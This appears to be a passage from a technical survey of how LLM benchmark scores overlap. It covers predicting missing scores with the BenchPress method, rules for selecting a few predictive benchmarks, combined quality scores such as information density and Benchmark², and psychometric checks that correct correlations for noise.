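| −0.64 | MATH and MuSR, 188 models | 0.42 | 1.42 |

The last two columns can lead to different conclusions. By effective dimensionality, MATH and MuSR overlap more among the 188 models than in the full population, but their average represents each of them much less well. It correlates at 0.42 with each benchmark, so it accounts for only 18% of the variance in either. Anyone choosing among those 188 models would therefore do better to look at the two scores separately, and developers should check the signs of the correlations before combining scores.

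## Choosing a few benchmarks that predict the rest

If two benchmarks overlap, a model's score on one should help predict its score on the other. Researchers can check this by hiding a model's known score, estimating it from the model's other scores, and comparing the two. If the error is small, the hidden score was largely redundant for that population of models. A developer who can estimate most of a scorecard from a few benchmarks may not need to run the whole set on every version of a model. This is similar to predicting a full benchmark score from a subset of items, but it requires only a score matrix, not the results on individual items.

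### How BenchPress predicts a score

In June 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos introduced BenchPress, built on their May 2026 matrix of public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. Even after this filtering, the matrix contains 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of its cells. BenchPress predicts the missing scores in four steps.

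1. It puts percentage scores on a logit scale, ln(*s* / (100 − *s*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. A rise from 90% to 95% counts as 0.75 on this scale, and a rise from 50% to 55% as only 0.20.
2. It standardizes each benchmark, so that the known scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. It gives each model two numbers, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and each benchmark two numbers, *v*₁ and *v*₂. It chooses them so that the formula below fits the known scores closely, with a small penalty for large values.
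4. It applies the formula to the empty cells and converts the results back to ordinary scores.

predicted value = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

The offsets are the differences between the overall mean and the averages for that model and that benchmark.

Suppose scores on a benchmark have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale. A model has an offset of 0.8 and the numbers 0.5 and −0.4, and the benchmark has the numbers 0.6 and 0.5. Standardization makes the overall mean and the benchmark offset zero, so the model's predicted score is 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.6) + (−0.4 × 0.5) = 0.9 standard deviations above the benchmark's mean. That is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 on the logit scale, or a score of 79%.

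Zeng and Papailiopoulos call the matrix "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers per model largely determine its scores. BenchPress itself uses three, counting the model's offset. Their best evidence is that a simpler method without offsets predicted hidden scores most accurately with two factors, and adding more made it less accurate. When they held out the newest 17 models, two factors were still best on the logit scale, but one, two or three did about equally well on raw scores. The small complete blocks mentioned near the start are weaker evidence, because the widest has only six models, and six models can differ from each other in at most five directions.

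The first factor is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The second separates long-context and coding benchmarks from web search and competition mathematics. It has little to do with overall strength, and it places Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the much newer GPT-5.5.

To test the predictor, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid about half of each model's scores. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 for guessing each benchmark's average. On an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. But some errors were much larger, and intervals wide enough to contain the true score 90% of the time spanned about 27 points.

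They also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden scores from the results of the five most similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when they hid the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 when they included the names. The names may have helped by indicating what the benchmarks test, or by letting GPT-5.5 reproduce published results from its training data.

### Five benchmarks instead of 133

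Zeng and Papailiopoulos then looked for a small set of benchmarks from which BenchPress could predict the other scores. They used greedy selection, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever benchmark lowers the error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields), Codeforces ratings (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Predicting from these five scores gave a median error of 3.93 points. When limited to cheap benchmarks, the search chose GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (code editing), MATH-500 and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), and the error was 4.55. This came close to the best of all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks, which had an error of 4.47.

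The figure of 3.93 understates the error on the other benchmarks, because the calculation counts the scores on the five chosen benchmarks as predictions with zero error. If every model had all five scores, 420 of the 2,604 errors (16%) would be zero by definition. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the five using the same matrix they used to measure the error. They warn against treating the set as a permanent recommendation and advise repeating the search when the matrix changes.

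A stricter test used 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each one, BenchPress used only the scores of models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores, chosen at random. The typical model's median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The known scores again count as zero errors, which matters more when more scores are known. The typical model in this test had 34 scores, so revealing ten of them makes 29% of its errors zero. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores. With ten zeros, the median of its 21 errors is the smallest of the other eleven, so its reported error of 0.5 points describes roughly the best prediction rather than a typical one. The results with five known scores are a better guide because fewer of the errors are zero.

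### Where the predictions fail

Some models were about 40 times harder to predict than others. Errors were larger for models with few known scores or no similar model in the matrix, and for low-scoring and non-reasoning models. They were also larger for benchmarks with widely spread scores, few tested models, or no strong correlation with another benchmark. Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category made no clear difference, which fits the earlier finding that category labels are a poor guide to which benchmarks overlap.

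Of the 132 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could compare, 127 had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with at least one other benchmark. The safety part of a suite called OLMES was the hardest to match, with a highest correlation of 0.62. The 127 matches are weak evidence of redundancy because a pair needed only five models in common. With five models, about 7 in 100 pairs of unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.85 by chance, positive or negative, so a benchmark with a hundred possible partners would probably have at least one such match anyway.

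### Four selection rules

BenchPress chooses benchmarks by trying them out in its own predictor. Another approach is to choose them directly from the correlations between benchmarks, and *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compares four rules for what to maximize. In the formulas, *R* is the correlation matrix for all the benchmarks, *A* is the chosen set, and *R*_A and *R*_rest are the parts of the matrix for the chosen and unchosen benchmarks. The determinant, det, of a correlation matrix is 1 when the benchmarks are unrelated and close to 0 when some of them nearly repeat others.

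- **Entropy**: log det *R*_A. This is highest when the chosen scores are jointly hard to guess. Greedy selection adds the benchmark that the chosen ones predict worst.
- **Mutual information**: ½ log(det *R*_A · det *R*_rest / det *R*). This measures how much the chosen and unchosen scores have in common. Greedy selection adds a benchmark that the chosen ones predict badly but the remaining ones predict well.
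- **Explained variance**: Σⱼ *R*²(*j* | *A*). For each benchmark *j*, this is the share of its variance that a regression on all the chosen benchmarks explains, added up over every benchmark.
- **Facility location**: Σⱼ max_{i∈A} max(*r*ᵢⱼ, 0). This credits each benchmark with its correlation with the single best stand-in among the chosen ones. The name comes from the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near one.

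Smola calls the last two coverage objectives, because they reward a set for how well it predicts every benchmark. Explained variance follows directly from that goal. If the estimated correlations are right, *k* chosen benchmarks out of *N* will explain an average share of the variance in the others equal to

(explained variance − *k*) / (*N* − *k*)

Entropy and mutual information depend on determinants, so they respond to the factor by which uncertainty shrinks. Halving a tiny unexplained variance counts as much as halving a large one, although only halving the large one reduces the prediction error much.

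Facility location is a rougher measure than explained variance because it ignores what several benchmarks can predict together, but it guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. In practice, both coverage rules averaged more than 97% of the best value for sets of three benchmarks on Smola's four main matrices.

### Three chemistry tests, an average and an outlier

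Smola illustrates the rules with seven benchmarks. Three are nearly identical chemistry tests, two are only weakly related to chemistry, one is a slightly noisy average of those two, and one is an outlier that correlates with none of the others. Suppose the chemistry tests correlate at 0.95 with one another and at 0.2 with each weakly related test. The two weakly related tests don't correlate with each other. The noisy average correlates at 0.7 with each of them and at 0.28 with each chemistry test.

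Entropy ranks all benchmarks equally for the first pick, because every standardized benchmark has the same variance. Smola breaks the tie by choosing the benchmark with the highest explained variance, so entropy starts with a chemistry test, as do both coverage rules. The table shows what each candidate would then add as the second pick.

| Candidate | Variance still unexplained (entropy takes the highest) | Gain in explained variance | Gain in facility location |
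|---|---|---|---|
| Another chemistry test | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| A weakly related test | 0.96 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| The average | 0.92 | 1.82 | 1.72 |
| The outlier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The entropy rule selects the outlier, which is the hardest benchmark to predict but doesn't help predict the others. The coverage rules select the average of two benchmarks, which predicts both of them. A chemistry test and the average explain 56% of the variance in the other five benchmarks, while a chemistry test and the outlier explain only 39%.

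Mutual information picks the average first, because the other benchmarks jointly explain 98% of its variance, more than for any other candidate. It then adds a chemistry test, which gives the same pair as the coverage rules. Its third pick is a second chemistry test, which adds almost nothing to the first but scores well because the remaining chemistry test predicts it so closely. With these correlations, it only narrowly beats the outlier. The coverage rules pick the outlier third, once their first two picks predict the other benchmarks well. Their three picks explain 70% of the variance in the remaining four benchmarks, compared with 59% for entropy's picks and 48% for mutual information's.

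The set with the highest entropy is therefore not the set that best predicts the other scores. An outlier benchmark's score is hard to predict, but knowing it doesn't help predict any other score. The previous section's method for selecting 12 agent benchmarks worked much like the entropy rule, because it kept adding whichever benchmark overlapped least.

Unless the outlier benchmark's low correlations are just noise, a developer who cares about the skill it tests has to run it, because no other score can replace it.

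### Results on eleven score matrices

Smola compared the rules on 11 score matrices from public leaderboards. In each test, Smola set aside a tenth of the models, chose benchmarks using the others, and used a linear formula to predict the held-out models' scores on the remaining benchmarks. The table gives the average R² with five chosen benchmarks on the four main matrices, which date from March and April 2026.

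| Score matrix | Models | Benchmarks | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 | 57 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB (text-embedding tasks) | 263 | 56 | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 118 | 114 | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| Early BenchPress matrix | 83 | 49 | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

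The 11 matrices and sets of three, five and ten benchmarks gave 32 comparisons. Facility location was significantly better than entropy in 15 and better than mutual information in 15, and was never significantly worse than either. Explained variance beat facility location in six, but by 0.005 at most. Some of the matrices share data, and Smola did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the number of wins overstates the evidence, although the direction is consistent. An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information because it seemed to beat entropy for small sets. Smola withdrew that advice after finding that entropy's first pick is an exact tie, which rounding errors had decided.

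Selecting by mutual information can pick a benchmark that the others predict well but that predicts them poorly. This is clearest in the pooled leaderboards, where the first pick was usually the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. By the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks explained 95% of the variance in that score, but the score alone predicted them with an R² of only 0.17. Selecting by explained variance usually picked the astronomy subject of MMLU first, which predicted the other benchmarks with an R² of 0.53.

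Selecting benchmarks by entropy has a different weakness, because it can favor those with leaked test questions. Smola simulated a leak by raising the scores of 30% of the models on one MTEB task by a fifth of the scale. The entropy rule then chose that task among its first five picks in 90% of the trials, because the inflated scores were harder to predict. The coverage rules never chose it among their first five.

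How much a good selection rule helps depends on how many questions can be used. Five random MMLU subjects already give an R² of 0.89, so a better rule can add little. When the selection was limited to 1% of MMLU's questions, facility location reached 0.84 if it took each subject's size into account, compared with 0.71 for random subjects. It reached only 0.37 if it ignored size, because large subjects used up the limit.

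On the early BenchPress matrix, no rule was significantly better than random choice, and most R² values were close to zero or negative. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report small errors, but they used a different test. A few bad misses can greatly lower R², because it squares the errors, but they barely change a median. Smola also predicted each model's scores from whichever of the five chosen scores it had, often fewer than five. In addition, the benchmarks in the early matrix had too few models in common to estimate the correlations well. Those estimates implied an R² of 0.76 for the explained-variance picks, but the actual value was −0.09. A simpler way of estimating the correlations raised it to 0.30, though random choice also rose, to 0.23.

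A more flexible predictor doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The neural network in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) had a higher R² than a standard regression method on the two sparse matrices but a lower R² on MMLU and MTEB.

### Why a predictable benchmark may still be worth running

Zeng and Papailiopoulos stress that a benchmark is still worth running when its score can be predicted. Running it exposes failures and possible leaks and shows how a model handles new kinds of data, and the results influence what developers try to improve. Prediction also requires actual scores from similar models, and if everyone relied on predictions, there would soon be no recent scores to learn from.

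A few old benchmarks also can't predict results on a new kind of test. When Smola chose benchmarks without using any results from one type of MTEB task, the chosen benchmarks predicted results on that type no better than randomly selected ones did.

The accuracy figures are also based on published scores, which researchers hid and then predicted. A developer may leave out a benchmark on which a model does badly, and that missing score could be much harder to predict than the published ones. Nobody can measure the error on unreleased scores. Smola's method likewise assumes that scores are missing at random, which Smola considers unlikely.

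The published scores also come from tests with different prompts, reasoning budgets and testing software. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the software alone can move a score by more than five points, which is more than BenchPress's median error. BenchPress therefore predicts roughly what a developer or leaderboard would report, rather than what a controlled test would find. Some of its error must come from these differences, and no predictor could remove that part without knowing the settings.

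An error of four or five points matters little when separating weak models from strong ones, but it can change the order of models at the frontier. BenchPress correctly ordered 92.1% of model pairs whose true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, but only 83.8% of all untied pairs. The top tenth of its completed leaderboards contained 72% of the models that belonged there. Real scores raise these figures somewhat, because BenchPress filled in only the hidden cells. Like scores on small subsets of items, such predictions are better suited to choosing between training runs than to public claims.

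The old correlations may also not hold for a new kind of model. BenchPress predicted the newest third of the models better after learning from the middle third than from the oldest third, so its matrix needs regular updates. In one test, Smola used 30 models from the first release of HELM Lite, a general leaderboard, to predict 61 later ones. Facility location reached an R² of 0.72, but much of that came from tracking how the newer models differed from the old ones as a group. Measured against the newer models' own average, the R² was 0.37. On MTEB, the R² fell from 0.77 to an average of 0.62 when Smola held out all the models from one developer, and to 0.32 when that developer was Jina AI.

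Developers may also train specifically for the five benchmarks once they know which ones count. Scores on those five could then rise without the usual improvement in other skills. Smola suggests making some benchmarks mandatory and running the full set periodically, which would show whether the old predictions still hold.

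## Combined scores for benchmark quality

A benchmark can have correct answer keys and still be too easy, or be difficult mainly because its keys are wrong. Several researchers have therefore combined separate measures into one score. They must decide whether each property counts for or against a benchmark, and how much a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. These decisions can change the result as much as the measurements do.

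### From entropy to a product of four measures

The "information density" of Li and colleagues starts from how surprising a model's results are:

*E*(*J*) = −*m* log₂(*m*₀) · *C*(*m*) − *n* log₂(*n*₀) · *C*(*n*)

Here *m* and *n* are the shares of items the model gets right and wrong, *m*₀ and *n*₀ are the shares the research community expects, and *C* is the share of those items that are sound. If the results match expectations and every item is sound, the formula reduces to ordinary entropy. The derivation takes four steps.

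1. It drops the term for correct answers, which now surprise nobody.
2. It replaces *n* with the difficulty score and *C*(*n*) with 1 minus the fallacy rate (the share of difficult items that are faulty). It treats log₂(1/*n*₀) as the same for every benchmark, so this factor doesn't affect comparisons.
3. It multiplies by 1 minus the redundancy score, to remove the information that has nothing to do with what the developer wants to test.
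4. It multiplies by the diversity score, because similar items give overlapping information.

The result is

information density ∝ (1 − fallacy) × difficulty × (1 − redundancy) × diversity

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For MMStar, the product is 0.865 × 0.546 × 0.946 × 0.827 = 0.37. The table gives the same calculation for seven of the 19 benchmarks, along with the plain average of the four factors.

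| Benchmark | 1 − fallacy | Difficulty | 1 − redundancy | Diversity | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.865 | 0.546 | 0.946 | 0.827 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| TaskMeAnything | 0.794 | 0.392 | 0.915 | 0.850 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| MME-RealWorld | 0.520 | 0.666 | 0.960 | 0.701 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Q-Bench | 0.720 | 0.373 | 0.825 | 0.951 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| HR-Bench | 0.631 | 0.380 | 0.887 | 0.205 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
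| A-OKVQA | 0.403 | 0.157 | 0.757 | 0.882 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| POPE | 0.443 | 0.119 | 0.438 | 0.383 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Li and colleagues publish the four measures but not these products. They decline to rank benchmarks by overall information density because "there is no best benchmark, only the most suitable one". The products therefore illustrate what the formula rewards. They also depend on the three models, from 2024 and early 2025, used for the difficulty scores.

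### Why the formula favors tests that every model fails

Dropping the term for correct answers is a good approximation only when models fail much more often than expected. Suppose the community expects 90% success. A correct answer then carries 0.15 bits and a wrong one 3.32. Correct answers supply only 4% of the total information if a model gets half the items wrong, but 29% if it gets the expected 10% wrong.

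A bigger problem is that the formula keeps *n*₀ fixed while difficulty rises. If every model fails every item, difficulty reaches its maximum of 1, and with *n*₀ at 10% each item would be worth 3.32 bits. But once researchers know that every model fails, they expect failure, so *n*₀ is 1 and log₂(1/*n*₀) is zero. If *n*₀ is updated to match the results, the formula gives ordinary entropy, which peaks when half the models fail. On a test that every model fails completely, the variance of the results is also zero, and so is the Fisher information for any model with no chance of success.

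Benchmarks with the same average difficulty can also contain very different items. Suppose every model passes the same half of one benchmark's items and fails the rest, while each item on another benchmark splits the models evenly. Both could have a difficulty of 0.5, but only the second can separate models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) avoids this problem by treating a benchmark as a distribution of difficulties, which makes it possible to look for difficulty levels with too few items. Wang and colleagues argue in *MetaEval* that methods for judging benchmark quality mostly measure difficulty and task diversity, and don't directly measure how well items discriminate between strong and weak models. None of the four factors in the product measures this either.

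### Is multiplication justified?

The fallacy rate covers only difficult items, so the first multiplication, difficulty × (1 − fallacy), gives the exact share of all items that are difficult and have no known fault. The share is 47% for MMStar, 35% for MME-RealWorld and 5% for POPE.

Multiplying by 1 − redundancy would be exact only if difficult items were as likely as easy ones to contain an unneeded input. That seems unlikely, because a model that answers an item correctly five times without the image will rarely fail it with the image. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 sound items. Models find 300 difficult, and one model can answer 200 of the others without the image. All 300 difficult items need their image, but multiplying 0.3 by 0.8 gives 0.24, as if only 240 did. The 200 easy items lower the score twice, once for being easy and once for being redundant. Li and colleagues justify the factor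 1 − redundancy as the overlap between an item's information and the information the developer wants, which they express as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They don't show that accuracy on masked items measures that angle.

The diversity factor has the largest effect on HR-Bench. If the benchmark's diversity were 1 instead of 0.205, its product would be a respectable 0.21, the same as Q-Bench's, instead of one of the lowest. But the diversity score is debatable because it also penalizes distinct questions about the same picture, which HR-Bench often has.

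How much a factor affects a product depends on the ratio between its highest and lowest values. Across the 19 benchmarks, that ratio is 5.6 for difficulty and 5.0 for diversity, but only 2.4 for 1 − fallacy and 2.2 for 1 − redundancy, so difficulty and diversity tend to affect the product most. In an average, a high value on one factor can more easily make up for a low value on another. Averaging puts Q-Bench above MME-RealWorld and A-OKVQA above HR-Bench, while multiplying puts them in the opposite order. MMStar comes first and POPE last by either method, so the choice of method affects the extremes less than the middle. Both methods describe an average item, so a test with 200 items can get the same score as one with 20,000.

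### What the low correlations show

Li and colleagues report mostly low correlations between the components of the four measures, and take this as evidence that the division into four is reasonable. The highest correlation between components of different measures is 0.52, between text redundancy and text diversity. But the correlation is that high only if the missing text redundancy results for the four two-option benchmarks are counted as zero. Across the other 15 benchmarks, it is about −0.1.

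The low correlations suggest that the measures aren't duplicates. They are weak evidence that the measures are valid, since a column of random numbers would also correlate weakly with the others. They can't justify multiplying the measures, because they compare averages *across* benchmarks, and multiplying requires that faults be unrelated among the items *within* a benchmark. With only 19 benchmarks, a correlation of about 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

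### More difficult, but hardly more diverse

Li and colleagues report that the leading benchmarks became more difficult (a slope of 0.387), less faulty (−0.370 for fallacy) and less redundant (−0.288) between 2022 and 2024, but that their diversity barely changed (0.079). They consider diversity the most important thing for developers to improve, and advise them to avoid similar images and questions written from a template.

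The contrast is smaller across all 19 benchmarks. Average difficulty rose from 0.27 for the eight benchmarks from before 2024 to 0.38 for the 11 from 2024, and average diversity rose from 0.66 to 0.74. Diversity scores vary so much within each period that the rise in diversity could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also found that in recent benchmarks, improving one property often worsens another. MME-RealWorld, for example, is the most difficult and least redundant of the 19, but it has a high fallacy rate and below-average diversity for 2024. Early benchmarks had more room to improve on all the properties at once.

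### Agreement, spread and expected order

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a different combined score in *Benchmark²*. They tested 11 open models on 15 text benchmarks and calculated three measures.

- **Ranking consistency** is the average Kendall's τ between the benchmark's ranking of models and the rankings from the other benchmarks in its domain. The domains are mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding.
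- **Discriminability** measures how widely the scores are spread: (*σ* / *s̄*) · √(share of model pairs more than two points apart). Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores and *s̄* is their mean.
- **Capability alignment deviation** is *e*^(−12 · inversion rate). An inversion occurs when a larger model fails an item that a smaller model from the same family passes. Despite the name, a high value is good.

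The overall score is

0.3 · (consistency + 1)/2 + 0.3 · discriminability + 0.4 · alignment

For AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, this gives 0.3 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.79, the highest of the 15.

| Benchmark | Range of model scores | Consistency | Discriminability | Alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0–53% | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Omni-MATH | 0–62% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
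| ARC | 56–95% | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 | 49–87% | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27–71% | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 24–53% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

AIME ranks first even though it has the lowest consistency of the 15 benchmarks. Consistency hardly affects the ranking because it ranges only from 0.52 to 0.79, which changes the overall score by at most 0.04. Differences in alignment can change the score by up to 0.26, and differences in discriminability by up to 0.20.

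Both measures tend to favor very difficult tests. Discriminability divides the standard deviation of the scores by their mean, so a standard deviation of ten points gives a ratio of 0.5 when the average score is 20% but only 0.125 when it is 80%. Reporting error rates instead of accuracy in the second case would raise the ratio to 0.5, even though the results are the same. The two-point threshold also doesn't account for noise. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so one lucky answer can make two models count as meaningfully different.

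Alignment is high when models nearly always fail or nearly always succeed, because few inversions are then possible. If two models' results are independent, the inversion rate is the strong model's failure rate times the weak model's success rate.

| Strong model's accuracy | Weak model's accuracy | Inversion rate | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 0.58 |
| 60% | 40% | 16% | 0.15 |
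| 95% | 90% | 4.5% | 0.58 |

The middle test separates the two models by the widest margin but gets by far the lowest alignment. This may partly explain why AIME, which is very difficult for these models, and ARC, which is fairly easy, have the highest alignment of the 15 benchmarks, and why MMLU-Pro does badly.

The formula can give a high overall score to a test that can't distinguish most models from one another. Suppose ten of the 11 models fail every item and the largest model in one family solves 10%. Discriminability would be about 1.35, although Qian and colleagues describe it as running from 0 to 1, and alignment would be a perfect 1. The overall score would be at least 0.80, which is higher than AIME's.

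The measure also assumes that a larger model should pass every item that a smaller model in the same family passes. This is safer than assuming a single order for all models, but the measure would still penalize a sound question that larger models fail because they have learned a misconception more thoroughly. The set of models is also narrow, since nine of the 11 are Qwen models or DeepSeek models built on Qwen.

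### Choosing items by quality score

Qian and colleagues also used their measures to shorten the benchmarks. Keeping the 35% of items with the best discriminability and alignment reproduced the full ranking with a Kendall's τ of 0.93. A random 35% reached 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the selection made no clear difference to the ranking. But it did make the ranking more stable when they resampled the items, with an average τ of 0.69 between resampled rankings, compared with 0.59 for both random selection and the full benchmarks.

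Some of this stability follows from how Qian and colleagues chose the questions. Selecting questions that large models pass and small ones fail is bound to separate large models from small ones. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 63.5% on the full set to 97.1% on the selected questions, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 13.3% to 4.2%. The researchers also ranked three models that they had not used for the selection, and these models moved by an average of one place out of 14. But all three were Qwen2.5 base models, and the researchers had used the instruction-tuned versions of these models to choose the questions, so this check can't show that the selection works for an unrelated family.

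Adding ranking consistency as a third criterion lowered τ from 0.93 to 0.65. Consistency is measured for each benchmark as a whole, so filtering by it removes entire benchmarks, and the remaining ones can hardly be expected to reproduce the ranking from all 15. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that consistency is a poor measure.

### Hardness, separability and diversity

*The Measure of All Measures*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, proposes hardness, separability and diversity as measures of benchmark quality. It applies them to tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, instruction following and agentic tasks. Including separability addresses the main gap in Li and colleagues' product, because a test that every model fails can be very hard without separating the models. The paper also derives a leaderboard index that gives models more credit for solving hard items. Such an index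 needs reliable answer keys. If a key is wrong and most models answer correctly, the item will look hard, and a model could earn extra credit by giving the same wrong answer as the key.

*AutoBencher* (2024), a method for building benchmarks automatically, defines the same terms differently. It defines difficulty as the lowest error rate of any model, so MMLU had a difficulty of 0.14 when the best model scored 86%. This measures how much the best model could still improve, and adding weak models doesn't change it. Among topics that are important enough, AutoBencher then looks for those with the highest weighted sum of difficulty, separability and novelty (how much a test reveals beyond existing benchmarks). Because the scores are added rather than multiplied, high difficulty can compensate for zero separability.

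*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) measures separability as the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than their statistical uncertainty. This improves on Benchmark²'s fixed threshold of two points. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports separability of 84.4% for its own benchmark, 80% for Arena-Hard and 73.3% for AlpacaEval 2.0. These percentages are consistent with a comparison of ten models, which form 45 pairs. If so, the new benchmark separated only two more pairs than Arena-Hard.

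Zhou and colleagues rank 11 benchmarks on each measure and add up the ranks, which avoids choosing weights for measures on different scales. Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, had the best total, but no benchmark did well on every measure. Adding ranks treats a tiny difference between benchmarks with adjacent ranks the same as a huge one. A benchmark's total also depends on which others are included, so adding a twelfth could reverse the order of two existing ones.

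### When agreement counts for and against a benchmark

Benchmark² scores a benchmark higher if it ranks models as other benchmarks do, but the redundancy measures in earlier sections count the same agreement against it. The consistency formula in Benchmark² is nearly the same as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' formula for redundancy.

Suppose a new mathematics test ranks 11 models, which form 55 pairs. It puts 52 of the pairs in the same order as each of four established mathematics tests, and the other three in the opposite order. Kendall's τ is (52 − 3)/55 = 0.89. Benchmark² would give the new test 0.28 of the 0.30 available for consistency. Read as a measure of redundancy, the same 0.89 means the test adds almost nothing to the other four. If it agreed on only 30 pairs, τ would be 0.09, and the test would lose nearly half of its credit for consistency but look like a valuable addition by the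 redundancy measure.

The right verdict depends on what the new test is for. A developer may want to replace an old test because its questions have leaked or because it is expensive to run. High agreement with the old test is then a good sign, ideally measured on models tested before the leak. A developer who wants to add a fifth test to the four has little reason to choose one that agrees with them so closely. AutoBencher fits this second case, marking MMLU down for novelty because MMLU's ranking of models had a 94% correlation with ARC's. In Benchmark², ARC shares the highest consistency score, which counts in its favour.

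Agreement can also mean that several benchmarks have the same flaw. If four multiple-choice tests all reward skill at eliminating options, a fifth that rewards the same skill will agree with them. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular, which is one reason they added two measures that don't need a reference. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* instead uses Chatbot Arena for comparison, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Agreement with those votes shows that a benchmark predicts people's preferences, but two benchmarks that both predict them well will probably be redundant.

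## Telling broad capability from narrow skill and noise

A benchmark may correlate weakly with others because it tests a skill that they don't, because it contains questions that have little to do with its subject, or because its scores are too noisy to correlate with anything. Two benchmarks may correlate strongly because both depend on one broad ability, or because developers improved two separate skills over the same period. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right.

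### Checking a correlation in four steps

The procedure below comes mostly from the theory of exams for people. It requires item-level results as well as overall scores.

1. Measure how reliable each benchmark is. Split its items into two random halves, score every model on both, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the halves correlate at *h*, the reliability of the full benchmark is about 2*h* / (1 + *h*), because a test twice as long is less noisy. Average the result over many splits, and keep questions about the same passage or image in the same half.
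2. Correct the correlation for noise by dividing it by √(reliability of A × reliability of B).
3. Remove the shared factor. Calculate a general score for each model from other benchmarks, and check whether A and B still correlate once that score is accounted for.
4. Read the items, starting with those that fit the rest of the benchmark worst.

Suppose benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.5. The two halves of A correlate at 0.33, which gives a reliability of 0.5, and the halves of B correlate at 0.82, which gives 0.9. The corrected correlation is

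0.5 / √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5 / 0.67 = 0.75

Even if A and B tested the same ability, noise would limit their observed correlation to about 0.67. Without correcting for noise, B explains 25% of the variance in A, and the other 75% appears to reflect a distinct skill. After the correction, 50% of A's variance is noise, 28% is shared with B, and only the remaining 22% could reflect a distinct skill.

The correction can't make up for a small sample of models. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.5 runs from 0.07 to 0.77. Dividing both ends by 0.67 gives 0.11 to 1.15, which includes impossible values above 1.

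Reliability also depends on which models are tested. If models average about 50% on 200 independent items, chance gives each score a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The reliability is 0.5 if the models' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and 0.9 if that standard deviation is 10.6 points. A benchmark can therefore seem more distinct from other benchmarks when an analyst looks only at the best models, just because their scores are close together.

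A split-half check detects only random errors. If the testing software misreads one model's answer format, that model loses points in both halves, so the loss looks like a reliable difference in ability.

For the third step, the correlation that remains between A and B is

(*r*_AB − *r*_AG · *r*_BG) / √[(1 − *r*_AG²)(1 − *r*_BG²)]

where G is the general score. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.75 after correction for noise. If each correlates at 0.85 with the general score, only 0.10 remains, so general ability accounts for nearly all of their overlap. If each correlates at 0.6 with the general score, 0.61 remains, and A and B must have something more specific in common. The two pairs of robot benchmarks that Navasardyan and Davtyan found to be nearly interchangeable were of this second kind.

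The response patterns used earlier to find faulty items also show which items to read first in the last step. *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists formatting quirks, odd answer keys and leaked questions as possible causes of a poor fit. Psychologists call the resulting differences in scores "construct-irrelevant variance", because the differences come from something other than the ability the test is supposed to measure.

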